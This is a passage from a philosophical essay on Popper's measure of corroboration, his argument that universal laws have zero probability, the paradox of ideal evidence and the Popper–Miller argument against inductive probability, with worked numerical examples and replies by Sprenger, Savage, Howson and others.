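| Near-truism that the evidence leaves untouched | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 |
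| Refuted | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The first and fourth rows show the results Popper wanted. The bold hypothesis is well corroborated by its success, even though it is probably still false, and the test adds no corroboration to the near-truism, which is probably true.

The second and third rows are a problem for Popper's formula, because the first three hypotheses all passed the same test and the safest scored highest. Popper had joked that Keynes's theory amounts to the rule "Always choose the hypothesis which is most ad hoc", but someone who ranked these three hypotheses by Popper's own formula would be following that rule.

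Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by p(e) shows why this happens. If s is the severity, p(e|h)/p(e), then

C(h,e) = (s − 1) / (s + 1 − p(h|e))

The last term is the posterior probability. Among hypotheses that pass equally severe tests, those with higher posterior probabilities are therefore better corroborated, even though Popper introduced corroboration as an alternative to posterior probability.

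Díez (2011), in *On Popper's strong inductivism (or strongly inconsistent anti-inductivism)*, argues that the problem lies in Popper's conditions for corroboration, not just in his formula. When a hypothesis entails the evidence, two of these conditions require its corroboration to be higher if the evidence is less probable or the hypothesis is more probable. The posterior probability of such a hypothesis, p(h)/p(e), increases in the same two cases. Díez concludes that for predicted evidence, a measure that meets Popper's conditions is qualitatively indistinguishable from a conditional probability, and that Popper is therefore a strong and inconsistent inductivist.

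### Tacking on an irrelevant claim

Popper wanted corroboration to rise with the probability of the hypothesis because otherwise a hypothesis could take on an untested claim and remain just as well corroborated. Sprenger illustrates this with the wave theory of light, which, together with some auxiliary assumptions, implies the bright and dark bands that Thomas Young saw when he passed light through two slits. If we add to the wave theory the claim that the chicken came before the egg, the combined hypothesis still implies the bands. If corroboration depended only on the prediction, the combined hypothesis would be as well corroborated as the wave theory, even though nobody had tested the part about the chicken.

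Popper's formula does slightly better. Suppose the wave theory and its auxiliaries have a prior of 0.05, the claim about the chicken is independent of them and has a probability of 0.2, and the bands have a probability of 0.1. The combination then has a prior of 0.01 and a corroboration of 0.83, against 0.86 for the wave theory alone.

But these are the same numbers as in the first two rows of the table. The formula depends only on p(h), p(e) and p(e|h), so it gives the same result whether a hypothesis is improbable because it makes a bold claim about light or because someone has added an irrelevant claim about poultry.

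### Sprenger's impossibility results

Sprenger proves that other formulas of this type have the same trouble. He assumes that a degree of corroboration depends only on the three probabilities in Popper's formula, and asks whether a less probable hypothesis can be better corroborated than a more probable one when both give the evidence the same probability. Popper's talk of bold hypotheses suggests that it sometimes should be.

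One of the two results relies on a principle about likelihoods. Of two incompatible hypotheses, the first is better corroborated if the evidence is at least as probable given the first as given the second, and no more probable if the first is false than if the second is false, with at least one of these comparisons unequal. Suppose two rivals have prior probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01, and both imply evidence whose prior probability is 0.1. The evidence has a probability of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, if the first rival is false, and 0.09/0.99, or about 0.091, if the second is false. By the principle, the rival with the higher prior is better corroborated. Sprenger shows that this always happens when two incompatible hypotheses predict the evidence equally well and each makes it more probable than it was.

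A Popperian could reject this principle. The probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is false is an average over the alternatives, weighted by their priors, and Popper would not use such weights to judge how well a hypothesis did. Sprenger derives the principle from Popper's conditions only for hypotheses that are equally probable to begin with.

The other result is harder to avoid, because both of its requirements follow from Popper's conditions. First, adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis that entails the evidence never increases its corroboration. Second, irrelevant evidence does not change a hypothesis's corroboration. If a psychologist testing whether a high pitch makes voices easier to recognize also notes which weekdays are busy in the laboratory, those notes should not affect how well the hypothesis is corroborated.

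The proof has two steps. Adding irrelevant evidence with a probability of one half, such as the result of a coin toss, to e halves both p(e|h) and p(e), and by the second requirement it leaves the corroboration unchanged. So a hypothesis with p(e|h) = 0.5 and p(e) = 0.05 must be exactly as well corroborated as one with the same prior and the values 1 and 0.1. The same method converts any case into one where the hypothesis entails the evidence.

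Now suppose that in such a case a hypothesis with a prior of 0.01 is better corroborated than one with a prior of 0.05. Since the measure depends only on the three probabilities, the same must hold when the first hypothesis is the wave theory plus the chicken and the second is the wave theory alone. Adding the chicken would then increase the corroboration, which the first requirement forbids. So no such measure can rank the less probable hypothesis higher.

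Sprenger considers four responses. Scientists could drop one of the requirements, but each seems reasonable, and without the demand that boldness should sometimes help, corroboration would be the same as evidential support. They could split corroboration into several concepts, though it is unclear what these would be. They could stop trying to measure corroboration, but then they would lack an account of what they learn when a test fails to reject a hypothesis. Sprenger prefers the fourth response, which is to stop assuming that the three probabilities are enough and to compare a hypothesis with specific rivals, perhaps with the best-performing one.

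A coin shows why this might help. Suppose it lands heads 53 times in a hundred, which has a probability of 0.067 if the coin is fair. If every number of heads was equally probable beforehand, p(e) is 1/101, and the corroboration of "the coin is fair" is 0.74 (taking the prior of this exact hypothesis as 0). But if people were sure beforehand that the coin's chance of heads was between 40% and 60%, and spread their probability evenly over that range, p(e) is about 0.046 and the corroboration falls to 0.19. The results differ only because the first calculation includes coins outside that range, even those that land almost always heads or almost always tails, which nobody would consider serious rivals after these tosses.

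*Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) avoids averaging over rivals and replaces the probability of a hypothesis with its possibility. For the fair coin, it takes all the results that fit the hypothesis no better than 53 heads does, calls them corroborating cases, and adds up their probabilities under the hypothesis. The total is 0.62, which is also the p-value of a significance test. But if someone tosses the coin only once, "the coin is fair" gets the maximum value, 1, because heads and tails fit it equally well. So this measures how compatible a hypothesis is with the evidence, and Popper insisted that compatibility is not enough for corroboration.

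### Where the probabilities come from

Popper meant the probabilities in his formula to be logical ones, but he admitted that logic alone cannot fix them for measurable quantities such as length. This is because physicists may spread the probabilities evenly over a scale that a new theory later leads them to correct. He thought he had solved this problem for reports on samples, by treating every count as equally probable, but not for the general case.

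Rowbottom (2013), in *Popper's measure of corroboration and P(h|b)*, raises a more basic difficulty. If universal laws have a logical probability of zero, as Popper argued, the measure cannot be applied to them, although they are the hypotheses he cared about most. The usual definition of p(e|h) divides by p(h), so for these laws it gives 0 divided by 0. Popper anticipated the division by zero and constructed a version of the probability calculus in which p(e|h) still has a value.

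But his remedy does not restore the connection with content. Under it, every law has the maximum content, 1, so "All planets move in circles" and "All planets move in ellipses" have equal content, although the first rules out more. In 1967 Popper proposed another measure for such cases, 1/(d + 1), where d + 1 is the number of observations needed to refute the law. This gives 1/4 for circles and 1/6 for ellipses, but the formula for corroboration has no term for it.

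If the probabilities are not logical, they might be personal degrees of belief, and then two scientists could disagree about how well a theory had done in the same tests. In *A problem for Popper*, Rowbottom (2004) considers Gillies's middle way, intersubjective probabilities, which are degrees of belief that a group reaches together. In *Intersubjective corroboration*, Rowbottom (2008) argues that such a group has a better chance of principled agreement about corroboration than about Bayesian confirmation. The table gives this some support. If one scientist gives a hypothesis that predicts the evidence a prior of 0.05 and another gives it almost 0, their posteriors are 0.5 and almost 0, but their degrees of corroboration are 0.86 and 0.82. They still have to agree about p(e), though, and the coin example shows how much that can matter.

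### What a Popperian can answer

Popper denied that his corroboration formula, C(h,e), solved the problem of induction. He said that it measures corroboration only when e reports the severest tests scientists could devise, and that passing these tests never makes a theory probable, because infinitely many untested rivals always remain. This does not answer Díez's objection, which is about how the formula ranks hypotheses even when all the tests were severe.

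A better answer is that a hypothesis's content limits how much corroboration it can gain. In the table, the bold hypothesis could reach 0.99, while the hypothesis that claims only that the evidence would occur has already reached its limit of 0.90. Suppose that the bold hypothesis also predicts a second result, about which the other two imply nothing, and that the two results together have a probability of 0.02. If the second result occurs, the corroboration of the bold hypothesis rises from 0.83 to 0.97, while the others stay at 0.86 and 0.90. So the formula favours the bold hypothesis, but only after it has passed a test that its cautious rivals did not face. This is consistent with Sprenger's results, because they compare hypotheses on the same evidence and with the same likelihood. But a Popperian who gives this answer has to give up the idea that a bold hypothesis deserves more credit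 for the same success.

The other option is to return to Popper's 1934 position and do without the formula. Scientists can still say that Einstein's theory was better corroborated than Newton's after 1919, because it passed a test that Newton's failed. The British statistician I. J. Good objected that, without a quantitative criterion, nobody can tell which judgments of corroboration are sound. This objection is serious when two theories have passed different tests or belong to different sciences.

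Norton doubts that reports of survived tests alone would be enough for scientists. When sceptics attacked evolutionary theory and climate science, the US National Academy of Sciences and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published careful accounts of the reasoning behind them. Norton finds sustained inductive inference from the evidence to the theory in both accounts.

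## Why Popper gives hypotheses no probability

Philosophers who accept inductive inferences usually want to express the strength of those inferences as a probability. Popper refuses, for reasons that depend on whether his opponents treat probability as a frequency, a logical relation between statements, or a degree of belief.

In 1934 Popper argued mostly against treating the probability of a hypothesis as a frequency. Reichenbach had proposed that this probability is the proportion of true statements in some sequence. If the sequence consists of reports that agree or conflict with the hypothesis, then a hypothesis that conflicts with every second report has a probability of 1/2, although each conflicting report refutes it. If the sequence consists of hypotheses, we would need to know already which of them are true. We could instead count the ones nobody has refuted, but if scientists have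 refuted one hypothesis out of four, each of the four gets a probability of 3/4, including the refuted one. Reichenbach called Popper's results "completely untenable", though by Popper's account Reichenbach went on to describe the same two ways of counting. Keynes, Jeffreys and Carnap treated the probability of a hypothesis as a logical relation, so Popper needed other arguments against them.

### Informative theories are less probable

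"All planets move in circles" implies "All planets move in ellipses", so the first claim cannot be more probable than the second, whatever the evidence. But the first is more testable and can be better corroborated. Popper regarded this as the crucial point of his criticism. Scientists who wanted the highest possible probability would keep choosing weaker claims until they ended with statements like "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow", which has a probability of 1.

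Popper thought Keynes's view already led in this direction. Keynes had observed, correctly, that a generalization becomes more probable as it covers fewer things or claims less about them. For example, "Copper wires don't shrink when heated" is more probable than "All metals expand when heated". Keynes also wanted the favourable instances to be as varied as possible. Popper replied that instances from very different fields usually belong to very general theories, which are improbable by Keynes's own observation. Carnap accepted part of this consequence, writing in 1950 that science could do without laws, even for making predictions, though it was expedient to state them in textbooks. Popper answered that some scientists want to explain the world, and for that they need theories that go far beyond the observations.

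Popper is right that hypotheses with more content are less probable, and this shows that high probability cannot be the only aim of science. But it does not show that hypotheses have no probabilities. The comparison assumes that they have probabilities, and Popper's measure of content, 1 − p(h), is itself defined by one.

The ordering also holds only when one hypothesis implies the other. In the urn example, "all white" had more content than "half white" by Popper's measure, 0.8 against 0.2, but it was twice as probable after three white balls were drawn. Einstein's and Newton's theories of gravity are also incompatible, and the probability calculus allows the more informative of two such theories to become the more probable.

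*The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* distinguishes, as Carnap does, between a high probability and an increase in probability. A scientist who looks for large increases has no reason to prefer empty claims, since a tautology's probability is already 1 and cannot increase.

It is even possible to derive this preference from a wish for true and informative theories. Suppose a scientist who accepts a hypothesis gains its content, 1 − p(h), if it is true. If it is false, she has missed the truth of its denial and loses the content of that denial, which is p(h). Her expected gain after seeing the evidence is

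p(h|e) × (1 − p(h)) − (1 − p(h|e)) × p(h) = p(h|e) − p(h)

which is exactly the increase in probability. Lee and Pawitan use this difference as a measure of confirmation. It can never exceed 1 − p(h), so a hypothesis that rules out little has little to gain. In the earlier table of corroboration, the near-truism gets 0 and the hypothesis that rose from 0.05 to 0.50 gets 0.45. The boldest hypothesis, which rose from 0.01 to 0.10, gets only 0.09. This way of combining the two aims therefore avoids empty claims without always favouring bold ones, and someone who set the gains and losses differently would get a different ranking.

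### The probability of a law

Popper's other, more ambitious argument against logical probability appears in an appendix to the 1959 edition. He claims that in an infinite universe every law has a probability of zero, both before and after any finite amount of evidence.

Popper treats a law such as "All swans are white" as an endless list of statements, one for each place and time, denying that there is a non-white swan there. If each statement is as likely to be true as false, and the statements are independent, the first n statements have 2^n equally probable combinations of truth and falsity. Only one of these makes them all true, so the probability that the law holds for n cases is 1/2^n.

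Popper admits that one half is too low, because most places have no swans. But any fixed probability below 1 leads to the same result if the cases are independent. A probability of exactly 1 would not help, because the same reasoning would make "All swans are black" certain too. Both laws can be true only if there are no swans, which nobody thinks logic alone can establish.

He also considers Laplace's weaker assumption that every number of conforming cases from 0 to n is equally probable. This assumption, which he used for corroboration too, does not require independence. Under it, the probability that all n cases conform is 1/(n + 1).

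| Cases the law covers | Independent, each 0.5 | Independent, each 0.99 | All proportions equally probable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.90 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 8 × 10^−31 | 0.37 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 9 × 10^−302 | 0.00004 | 0.0010 |

The probabilities in all three columns tend to zero as the number of cases grows. As with the urn, a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays there. Popper adds that his argument does not need an infinite universe, because in a finite but very large one the probability of a law would be too small to matter.

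The last column uses Laplace's assumption, under which people do learn from experience. After a thousand white swans, the probability that the next is white is 1,001/1,002. The probability that the next thousand are all white is about 0.5, but for the next million it is about 0.001, and for all swans it is zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls confirming universal generalizations one of the most persistent challenges for systems of inductive logic. Popper points out that laws also have probability zero in Carnap's system if the universe is infinite.

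One response, mentioned in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, is to give up strict laws and consider claims such as "At least 99% of swans are white". On Laplace's assumption, observing a thousand white swans raises the probability of this claim to 0.99996. The weaker claim may be enough for swans, but a physicist who asserts the law of gravitation means that all bodies obey it.

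### Popper's defence of independence

Popper thinks independence is the only reasonable assumption for a purely logical probability. He argues that, before there is any information, one statement about a swan can make another more probable only if the two cases are connected, like tosses of a coin that influence later ones. Whether such a connection exists is a question of fact, so we cannot assume it on logical grounds. He also appeals to Hume's argument.

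Popper's opponents replied that we could never learn from experience if the cases were independent. If they are, the cases we have seen don't change the probability of those we haven't. Suppose there are only a thousand swans in the world, and someone has seen 990 of them, all white. If each swan's colour were like an independent toss of a fair coin, the probability that all thousand are white would now be 1/2^10, or about one in a thousand. It has risen only because there are fewer swans left to check, and someone who had seen no swans would give the same probability to the last ten being white. Popper accepted this, but he thought that people learn by corroborating laws, and that a law's corroboration can rise while its probability stays at zero.

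Popper had another reason to distrust the inference from past red things to the next red thing. He called it a belief in the magic of language, because "red" is only one of the predicates that fit everything seen so far, and someone can always construct another that also fits but leads to the opposite prediction. For example, any record of coin tosses fits both a mathematical formula that predicts heads next and another that predicts tails.

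Langtry (1977), in *Popper on Induction and Independence*, tried to prove that the independence assumption contradicts itself. The assumption gives "Everything is A" a probability of zero. But the statement that one particular thing is not A can also be written as a universal law, "Whatever is identical with this thing is not A". If the instances of that law are independent too, its probability is also zero. The same is true of every other individual, so "Something is not A", the denial of "Everything is A", has a probability of zero. A statement and its denial cannot both have a probability of zero.

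The error is in applying independence to the second law. Only one object can be identical with the thing in question, so if one of the law's instances is false, the others must be true. Popper assumed independence only for statements with no such logical connection. An endless series of fair coin tosses shows that his assumption is consistent, since "Every toss is heads" has a probability of 0 and "Some toss is tails" has a probability of 1. But Popper also has to show that no other assumption is reasonable.

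### Giving a law a positive prior

A product of infinitely many numbers below 1 is not always zero. Whiting (2014), in *Applying Popper's Probability*, gives the example of multiplying 1 − 1/n² for every n from 2 upwards:

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × 24/25 × … = 1/2

Whiting mentions this only in passing, but these numbers follow from a proposal that Lee and Pawitan trace to Jeffreys. Someone who adopts it gives half of her prior probability to the law that all cases conform and divides the other half evenly over the possible proportions of conforming cases, as Laplace did. Before any observation, the first case has a probability of 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 of conforming. If it does, the second has a probability of 8/9, and so on. These probabilities approach 1 quickly enough for their product to converge to 1/2, the prior she gave the law.

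After n favourable cases and no unfavourable ones, the likelihood of the law is 1. The likelihood of the alternative is 1/(n + 1), the same figure as in Popper's second calculation. The posterior probability of the law is therefore

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

or 0.92 after ten cases. By coincidence, this is also Laplace's figure for the next case. Broad (1944) states the general condition for such increases. Each favourable instance raises the probability of a law as long as the law did not start at zero and the instance was not already certain. In this example the probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then to 3/4 and 4/5.

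The next table keeps the same alternative and changes only the prior of the law.

| Prior of the law | After 10 cases | After 1,000 cases | After 1,000,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.9999 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Popper's prior of zero is very different from a merely sceptical one. Evidence can raise a law's probability from one in a million to one half, but if the probability starts at zero, even a million favourable cases will leave it there.

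Popper knew of Jeffreys's position and tried to refute it. Jeffreys had shown that if a law has a positive probability and its predictions keep coming true, the probability of its next prediction must tend to 1, because otherwise the probability of the law would eventually exceed 1. Popper replied with his two formulas for the coin. Both fit the record so far, so if both had positive priors, heads and tails would each have to be nearly certain on the next toss. Whiting answers that each probability is conditional on a different law. But in Jeffreys's formula the probability of the next prediction is conditional only on the record, so this does not answer Popper.

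Popper's objection fails for another reason. The number of successes needed to make a law's next prediction nearly certain depends on the law's prior, and infinitely many rival laws cannot all have priors above some fixed positive value. If the law "Every toss is heads" has the prior of one half described above, then after ten heads the probability of another is 143/144. A law that predicts ten heads and then a tail can have a prior of at most 1/264, which is so small that ten successes do not make the tail likely.

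Howson argued in 1973 that laws need not have a logical probability of zero. Peter Urbach, in the British Society for the Philosophy of Science's obituary *Colin Howson (1945-2020)*, credits this argument with removing an essential part of Popper's philosophy. In the 1960s the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka had already constructed logical probabilities that are positive for laws even in an infinite universe. One of his methods starts with the kinds of things that could exist. The two properties "raven" and "black" give four kinds: black ravens, non-black ravens, black things that aren't ravens, and everything else. If there is at least one thing in the world, there are fifteen possible combinations of kinds that exist. Seven of these include no non-black ravens. If all fifteen have the same weight, the prior of "All ravens are black" is 7/15, or 0.47.

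This prior depends on the vocabulary. If the language also distinguishes heavy things from light ones, there are eight kinds and 255 possibilities, of which 63 contain no ravens that aren't black. The same law then has a prior of 0.25, although nobody has learned anything new about ravens. This lends some support to Popper's complaint about the magic of language, but only as an objection to treating Hintikka's number as a truth of logic.

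In *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws*, Gabriele Contessa questions two of the three assumptions behind Popper's main argument that universal laws have zero logical probability. Rowbottom defends a narrower version, in which only some laws, such as Newtonian mechanics, need to have zero logical probability on any finite evidence. If scientists can corroborate such a law, corroboration cannot be the same as logical probability. This conclusion is much weaker than Popper's, and it does not affect Bayesians who do not claim that their priors come from logic.

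Popper's calculations assume either independence or that all proportions are equally probable, and the probability calculus requires neither. It also doesn't require a prior of one half for the law, and Lee and Pawitan ask what could justify that figure. The formula does not justify it, since a person could give the same prior to "All ravens are black until 2100 and white afterwards" and calculate just as correctly. Laws can therefore have positive probabilities, but the priors have to come from outside the calculus. Popper continued to argue against probabilistic support, and in 1983 he and David Miller published an argument that does not need zero priors.

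### Ordering laws by simplicity

In 1921, Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch suggested where the priors might come from. For any set of data, infinitely many incompatible laws would explain it. Their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so either almost all of them are zero or they form a decreasing series, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed ordering the laws by simplicity, measured by the number of adjustable quantities a law contains. The law y = ax has one and y = ax + bx² has two, so the first would have the higher prior.

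Popper agreed that scientists prefer laws with fewer adjustable quantities, but thought Wrinch and Jeffreys had the connection with probability backwards. The first law is a special case of the second, with b equal to zero, so it cannot be more probable, just as the claim about circles cannot be more probable than the claim about ellipses. Jeffreys had noticed this case, but Popper complained that Jeffreys never showed how to reconcile it with his ordering.

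Popper then tried to prove that every ordering fails. He imagined dividing a graph into tiny squares, so that only finitely many curves can be told apart. A law with more adjustable quantities fits more of these curves, so if every curve counts equally, that law is more probable. In any decreasing series of positive priors, only finitely many laws can share the highest prior, and some law outside that group will always have more adjustable quantities than any law in it. That law has a lower prior, although by Popper's count it should have a higher one. He concluded that the only consistent choice is to give every law a prior of zero.

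The proof depends on giving every curve equal weight. Suppose someone gives 0.5 to "All planets move in circles" and 0.25 to "All planets move in ellipses that are not circles". The probability of "All planets move in ellipses", circles included, is then 0.75, higher than 0.5, as the probability calculus requires. Popper considered separating the hypotheses this way and held that the non-circular ellipses must still be more probable, because more possibilities fit them. But this assumes that every possibility deserves equal weight, a principle that already failed in the cube factory example.

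Popper had a better objection to the details of Jeffreys's scheme. Jeffreys wanted to give the same prior to laws with the same number of adjustable quantities. But there are infinitely many laws with one adjustable quantity, such as y = ax, y = ax² and y = ax³, and infinitely many equal positive numbers add up to more than 1. This problem can be avoided by measuring a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can express it, because there are only finitely many programs of any given length. Hypotheses that need longer programs then get less weight. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) shows that with such a prior, evidence can confirm universal hypotheses. The weights depend on the programming language, though, and a program's length is no evidence that the world behaves as the program describes.

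### The paradox of ideal evidence

In 1958 Popper published an argument against the third meaning of probability, degrees of belief. Someone who knows nothing about a penny gives a probability of 1/2 to heads on some future toss. She then learns that a million tosses of this penny gave 500,000 heads, give or take twenty. Her probability for the future toss is still 1/2. Evidence that leaves a probability unchanged is by definition irrelevant, so she seems to have learned nothing from a million tosses. Popper thought this absurd and called it the paradox of ideal evidence.

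Popper blamed the assumption that the strength of a rational belief can be measured on a single scale, like temperature. Earlier philosophers, including Keynes, had seen that a probability does not show how much evidence lies behind it, and added a second measure, the weight of evidence. Popper thought that anyone who needed a second measure had already abandoned the theory. His own solution was to distinguish the statement "The next toss will be heads" from the hypothesis "This penny has an even chance of heads". The million tosses leave the probability of the first unchanged, but they strongly corroborate the second.

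Stigler (2024), in *Bayesian issues in the 1950s*, replies that Popper looked at only one number in the Bayesian's opinion. Someone who knows nothing about the penny spreads her belief over every possible chance of heads from 0 to 1, rather than simply believing that the chance is 1/2. If she spreads it evenly, the average is 1/2 and the standard deviation, a measure of the spread, is about 0.29. After a thousand tosses with five hundred heads, the average is still 1/2 but the standard deviation is about 0.016. Her probability that the chance of heads is between 0.45 and 0.55 has risen from 0.1 to more than 0.99.

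The American statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage had already written to Popper about this in March 1958. He saw no paradox in giving heads a probability of 1/2 in two very different states of knowledge, because they lead to different bets on other outcomes. Someone who knows that the penny is balanced gives a probability of 1/4 to two heads in a row and 1/8 to three. Someone with no experience of the penny gives higher probabilities, because a first head would make her suspect that it favours heads. The table shows the probabilities for a person who starts with the even spread.

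| | Before any toss | After 1,000 balanced tosses | Certain the penny is fair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next toss is heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Next two are heads | 0.333 | 0.2502 | 0.25 |
| Next ten are heads | 0.091 | 0.00102 | 0.00098 |
| Standard deviation of the chance of heads | 0.29 | 0.016 | 0 |

Savage's answer does not need a separate measure of weight, because all the figures in the first three rows are ordinary probabilities of ordinary events, and the thousand tosses change two of them a great deal. His letter also bears on Popper's zero probabilities. Savage remarked that if a person with no experience of the coin gives 1/4 to two heads and 1/8 to three, evidence will not change their later opinions. Popper's assumption that instances are independent has the same effect. Someone who gives a law about swans a probability of 1/2^n is already certain that the colours are as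 unconnected as the tosses of a fair coin, so that probability cannot represent ignorance.

Popper answered in April. He gave way on the phrase "degree of rational belief" but did not discuss the runs of heads. He wrote that his real objection was that statistical effects in physics have nothing to do with anyone's knowledge or belief, so physics needs an objective theory of probability. He added that he could not read Savage's book for at least five months. He reprinted the argument essentially unchanged in 1959.

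Stigler concludes that Popper misunderstood the mathematics of the position he was attacking. *Problems with Popper* (2012) goes further and judges Popper's grasp of elementary probability inadequate even for testing a possibly biased coin. That is too harsh, since he correctly calculated how well reports on a million tosses corroborate the hypothesis that the coin is fair. He also saw that the tosses are evidence about the coin's chance of heads, but he missed that a Bayesian can have degrees of belief about that chance, which the tosses change, as well as about the next toss.

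Popper's remark to Savage about physics is a separate point, and many Bayesians would accept it. Someone can hold that a radium atom has an objective chance of decaying within a year and still be more confident in some values of that chance than in others.

### Belief as a matter for psychology

Popper considers degrees of belief a matter for psychology, even if they behave as Savage described. This is because a scientist's confidence in a theory depends partly on her training, hopes and fears, which are not needed to appraise how well the theory is corroborated.

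Popper also disputes Ramsey and de Finetti's use of bets to measure belief. He argues that a sensible gambler tries to estimate the real odds, which depend on the coin or the die. These odds are the content of the gambler's belief and do not measure its strength. To measure that, Popper suggests asking how much of his fortune the gambler would stake, at even odds, on his estimate being correct. But this is still a bet on a hypothesis. Popper accepts that people have degrees of confidence in hypotheses and that bets can reveal them, but he objects to giving them any role in appraising a theory.

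Bayesians answer that they are describing how opinions must fit together, not how people feel. According to Urbach, Howson presented the rules of probability as laws of consistency, comparable to the laws of deductive logic. Logic identifies which beliefs cannot all be true, whoever holds them. Likewise, the person who gave 0.4 both to rain and to no rain made a mistake, whatever her temperament. On this view, Bayes's theorem is a rule of method that specifies how a scientist's confidence in a theory should change if it is to remain consistent with her other opinions.

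This answers the charge that degrees of belief are merely psychology, but consistency does not settle what a scientist should believe to begin with. In a recorded message to his colleague Allen Wallis in October 1957, Savage said he was firmly convinced that extrasensory perception does not exist and that it would take tremendous amounts of data to change his mind. He explained that the influence of the prior disappears as evidence accumulates, but how fast this happens depends on the prior. The earlier table of priors shows that after a thousand favourable cases, two consistent scientists may give the same law probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001. Popper would say that neither figure measures how well the law has done in its tests.

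A Bayesian can report the Bayes factor, which both scientists accept. In that table, a thousand favourable cases multiply the odds in favour of the law by 1,001, whatever the prior. This factor comes close to what Popper wanted from an appraisal because it describes the evidence and not the scientist. But the scientists agree on it only because they share the same alternative to the law, in which all proportions of white swans are equally probable. If one of them expected nearly all swans to be white even without a law, her factor would be much smaller.

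## The Popper–Miller argument against probabilistic support

Popper's argument that laws have zero probability depends on assumptions that Bayesians can reject, such as the independence of a law's instances. Popper and his former assistant David Miller tried to do without these assumptions in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* (*Nature*, 1983). The proof allows hypotheses to have probabilities above zero and evidence to raise them. Popper and Miller deny only that the increase is ever inductive, meaning that it ever supports what a hypothesis says beyond the evidence.

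### Splitting the support in two

Popper and Miller define the support that evidence e gives a hypothesis h as the increase in its probability:

s(h,e) = p(h|e) − p(h)

They then split h into two statements, "h or e" and "h or not-e", which together are equivalent to h. If h is true, both are true. If h is false, the first is true only if e is true and the second only if e is false, so they cannot both be true.

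The support for h is the sum of the support for these two statements. At least one of them is always true, since either e or not-e is. When that is so for a pair of statements, their probabilities add up to 1 plus the probability that both are true. Here that gives

p(h or e) + p(h or not-e) = 1 + p(h)

The same equation holds after someone learns e, and subtracting the old version from the new one gives

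s(h,e) = s(h or e, e) + s(h or not-e, e)

Once e is known, "h or e" is certain, so its probability has risen by 1 − p(h or e). The statement "h or not-e" is then true only if h is, so its probability has become p(h|e). Beforehand it could be false only if e was true and h false, so its probability was 1 − p(e) × (1 − p(h|e)). The difference between the new and the old probability is −(1 − p(e)) × (1 − p(h|e)), and the full equation is

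s(h,e) = [1 − p(h or e)] − [1 − p(e)] × [1 − p(h|e)]

Neither bracketed product can be negative, so e never lowers the probability of "h or e" and never raises that of "h or not-e".

The urn from the earlier example holds either only white balls, with a prior probability of 0.2, or equal numbers of white and black. Let h be "the urn is all white" and e "the first two balls drawn are white". The probability of e is 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/4, or 0.4. Because h implies e, drawing two white balls raises the probability of h from 0.2 to 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, so the total support is 0.3.

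Because h implies e, "h or e" is simply e, and its probability rises from 0.4 to 1. The other statement, "h or not-e", means "if the first two balls are white, the urn is all white". Its probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5. It started high mainly because drawing at least one black ball, which had a probability of 0.6, would have made it true, and the two white balls have ruled that out. The support of 0.3 is therefore the rise of 0.6 minus the fall of 0.3.

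Popper and Miller concluded that "all probabilistic support is purely deductive", because evidence supports the part of a hypothesis that it implies and always counts against the rest. They called this result "completely devastating to the inductive interpretation of the calculus of probability".

The similarly named Miller–Popper paradox concerns whether one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Eyre (2023), in *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox*, concludes that the ranking of two such theories is stable once scientists allow for errors in their measurements and predictions. He warns readers not to confuse the paradox with the Popper–Miller theorem, which his solution does not affect.

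### What a hypothesis says beyond the evidence

Nobody disputes the algebra, but the conclusion about induction also needs the premise that "h or not-e" is, in Popper and Miller's words, "all of h that goes beyond e". Their reason is that "h or not-e" is the weakest statement that implies h when added to e. Any statement that does so must imply "if e, then h", which is equivalent to "h or not-e".

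The main objection is that most of the content of h that goes beyond e follows from neither statement alone. In the urn example, "the third ball will be white" follows from h and goes beyond the first two draws. It does not follow from "the first two balls are white" or from "h or not-e", which is true whenever the first ball is black, whatever the third one is. It follows only from the two statements together. The evidence supports it, because drawing two white balls raises its probability from 0.6 to 0.75.

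Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* reports that critics produced many such examples, from simple logical ones to scientific cases. Colin Howson and the physicist Allan Franklin wrote in 1994 that philosophers had "almost uniformly rejected" the premise.

Popper and Miller replied in a longer 1987 paper, *Why probabilistic support is not inductive*. They agreed that the examples were correct but called the objection "devoid of merit", because it did not show that evidence can raise the probability of a statement with which it has no deductive connection. They counted even very weak connections, so for them "the third ball is white" and "the first two balls are white" are deductively dependent because both imply "either the third ball is white or the first two are". The two statements would ordinarily count as logically independent, since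 any combination of truth and falsity is possible.

*Deduction, Induction and Probabilistic Support* points out that, on Popper and Miller's definition, two statements are deductively independent only if the falsity of one implies the truth of the other. Evidence e can never raise the probability of a statement that is independent of it in this sense. The statement is true whenever e is false, so learning e rules out only cases in which the statement is true. If induction can occur only between statements that are independent in this sense, it follows from the definition that inductive support cannot be positive. People who think that two white balls support a prediction about the third have no reason to accept that definition.

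Miller also tried to shift the burden of proof. If critics disliked this account of what goes beyond the evidence, they should supply a better one. In 1990 he called this "a problem for those who believe in induction, not for us". The challenge is reasonable, but a proof of impossibility still needs a premise that its opponents cannot easily deny. Mura took up the challenge the same year in *When Probabilistic Support is Inductive*, defining "going beyond" so that typical predictions from past cases are purely inductive. Elby offered another definition in 1994.

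### The part that the evidence implies

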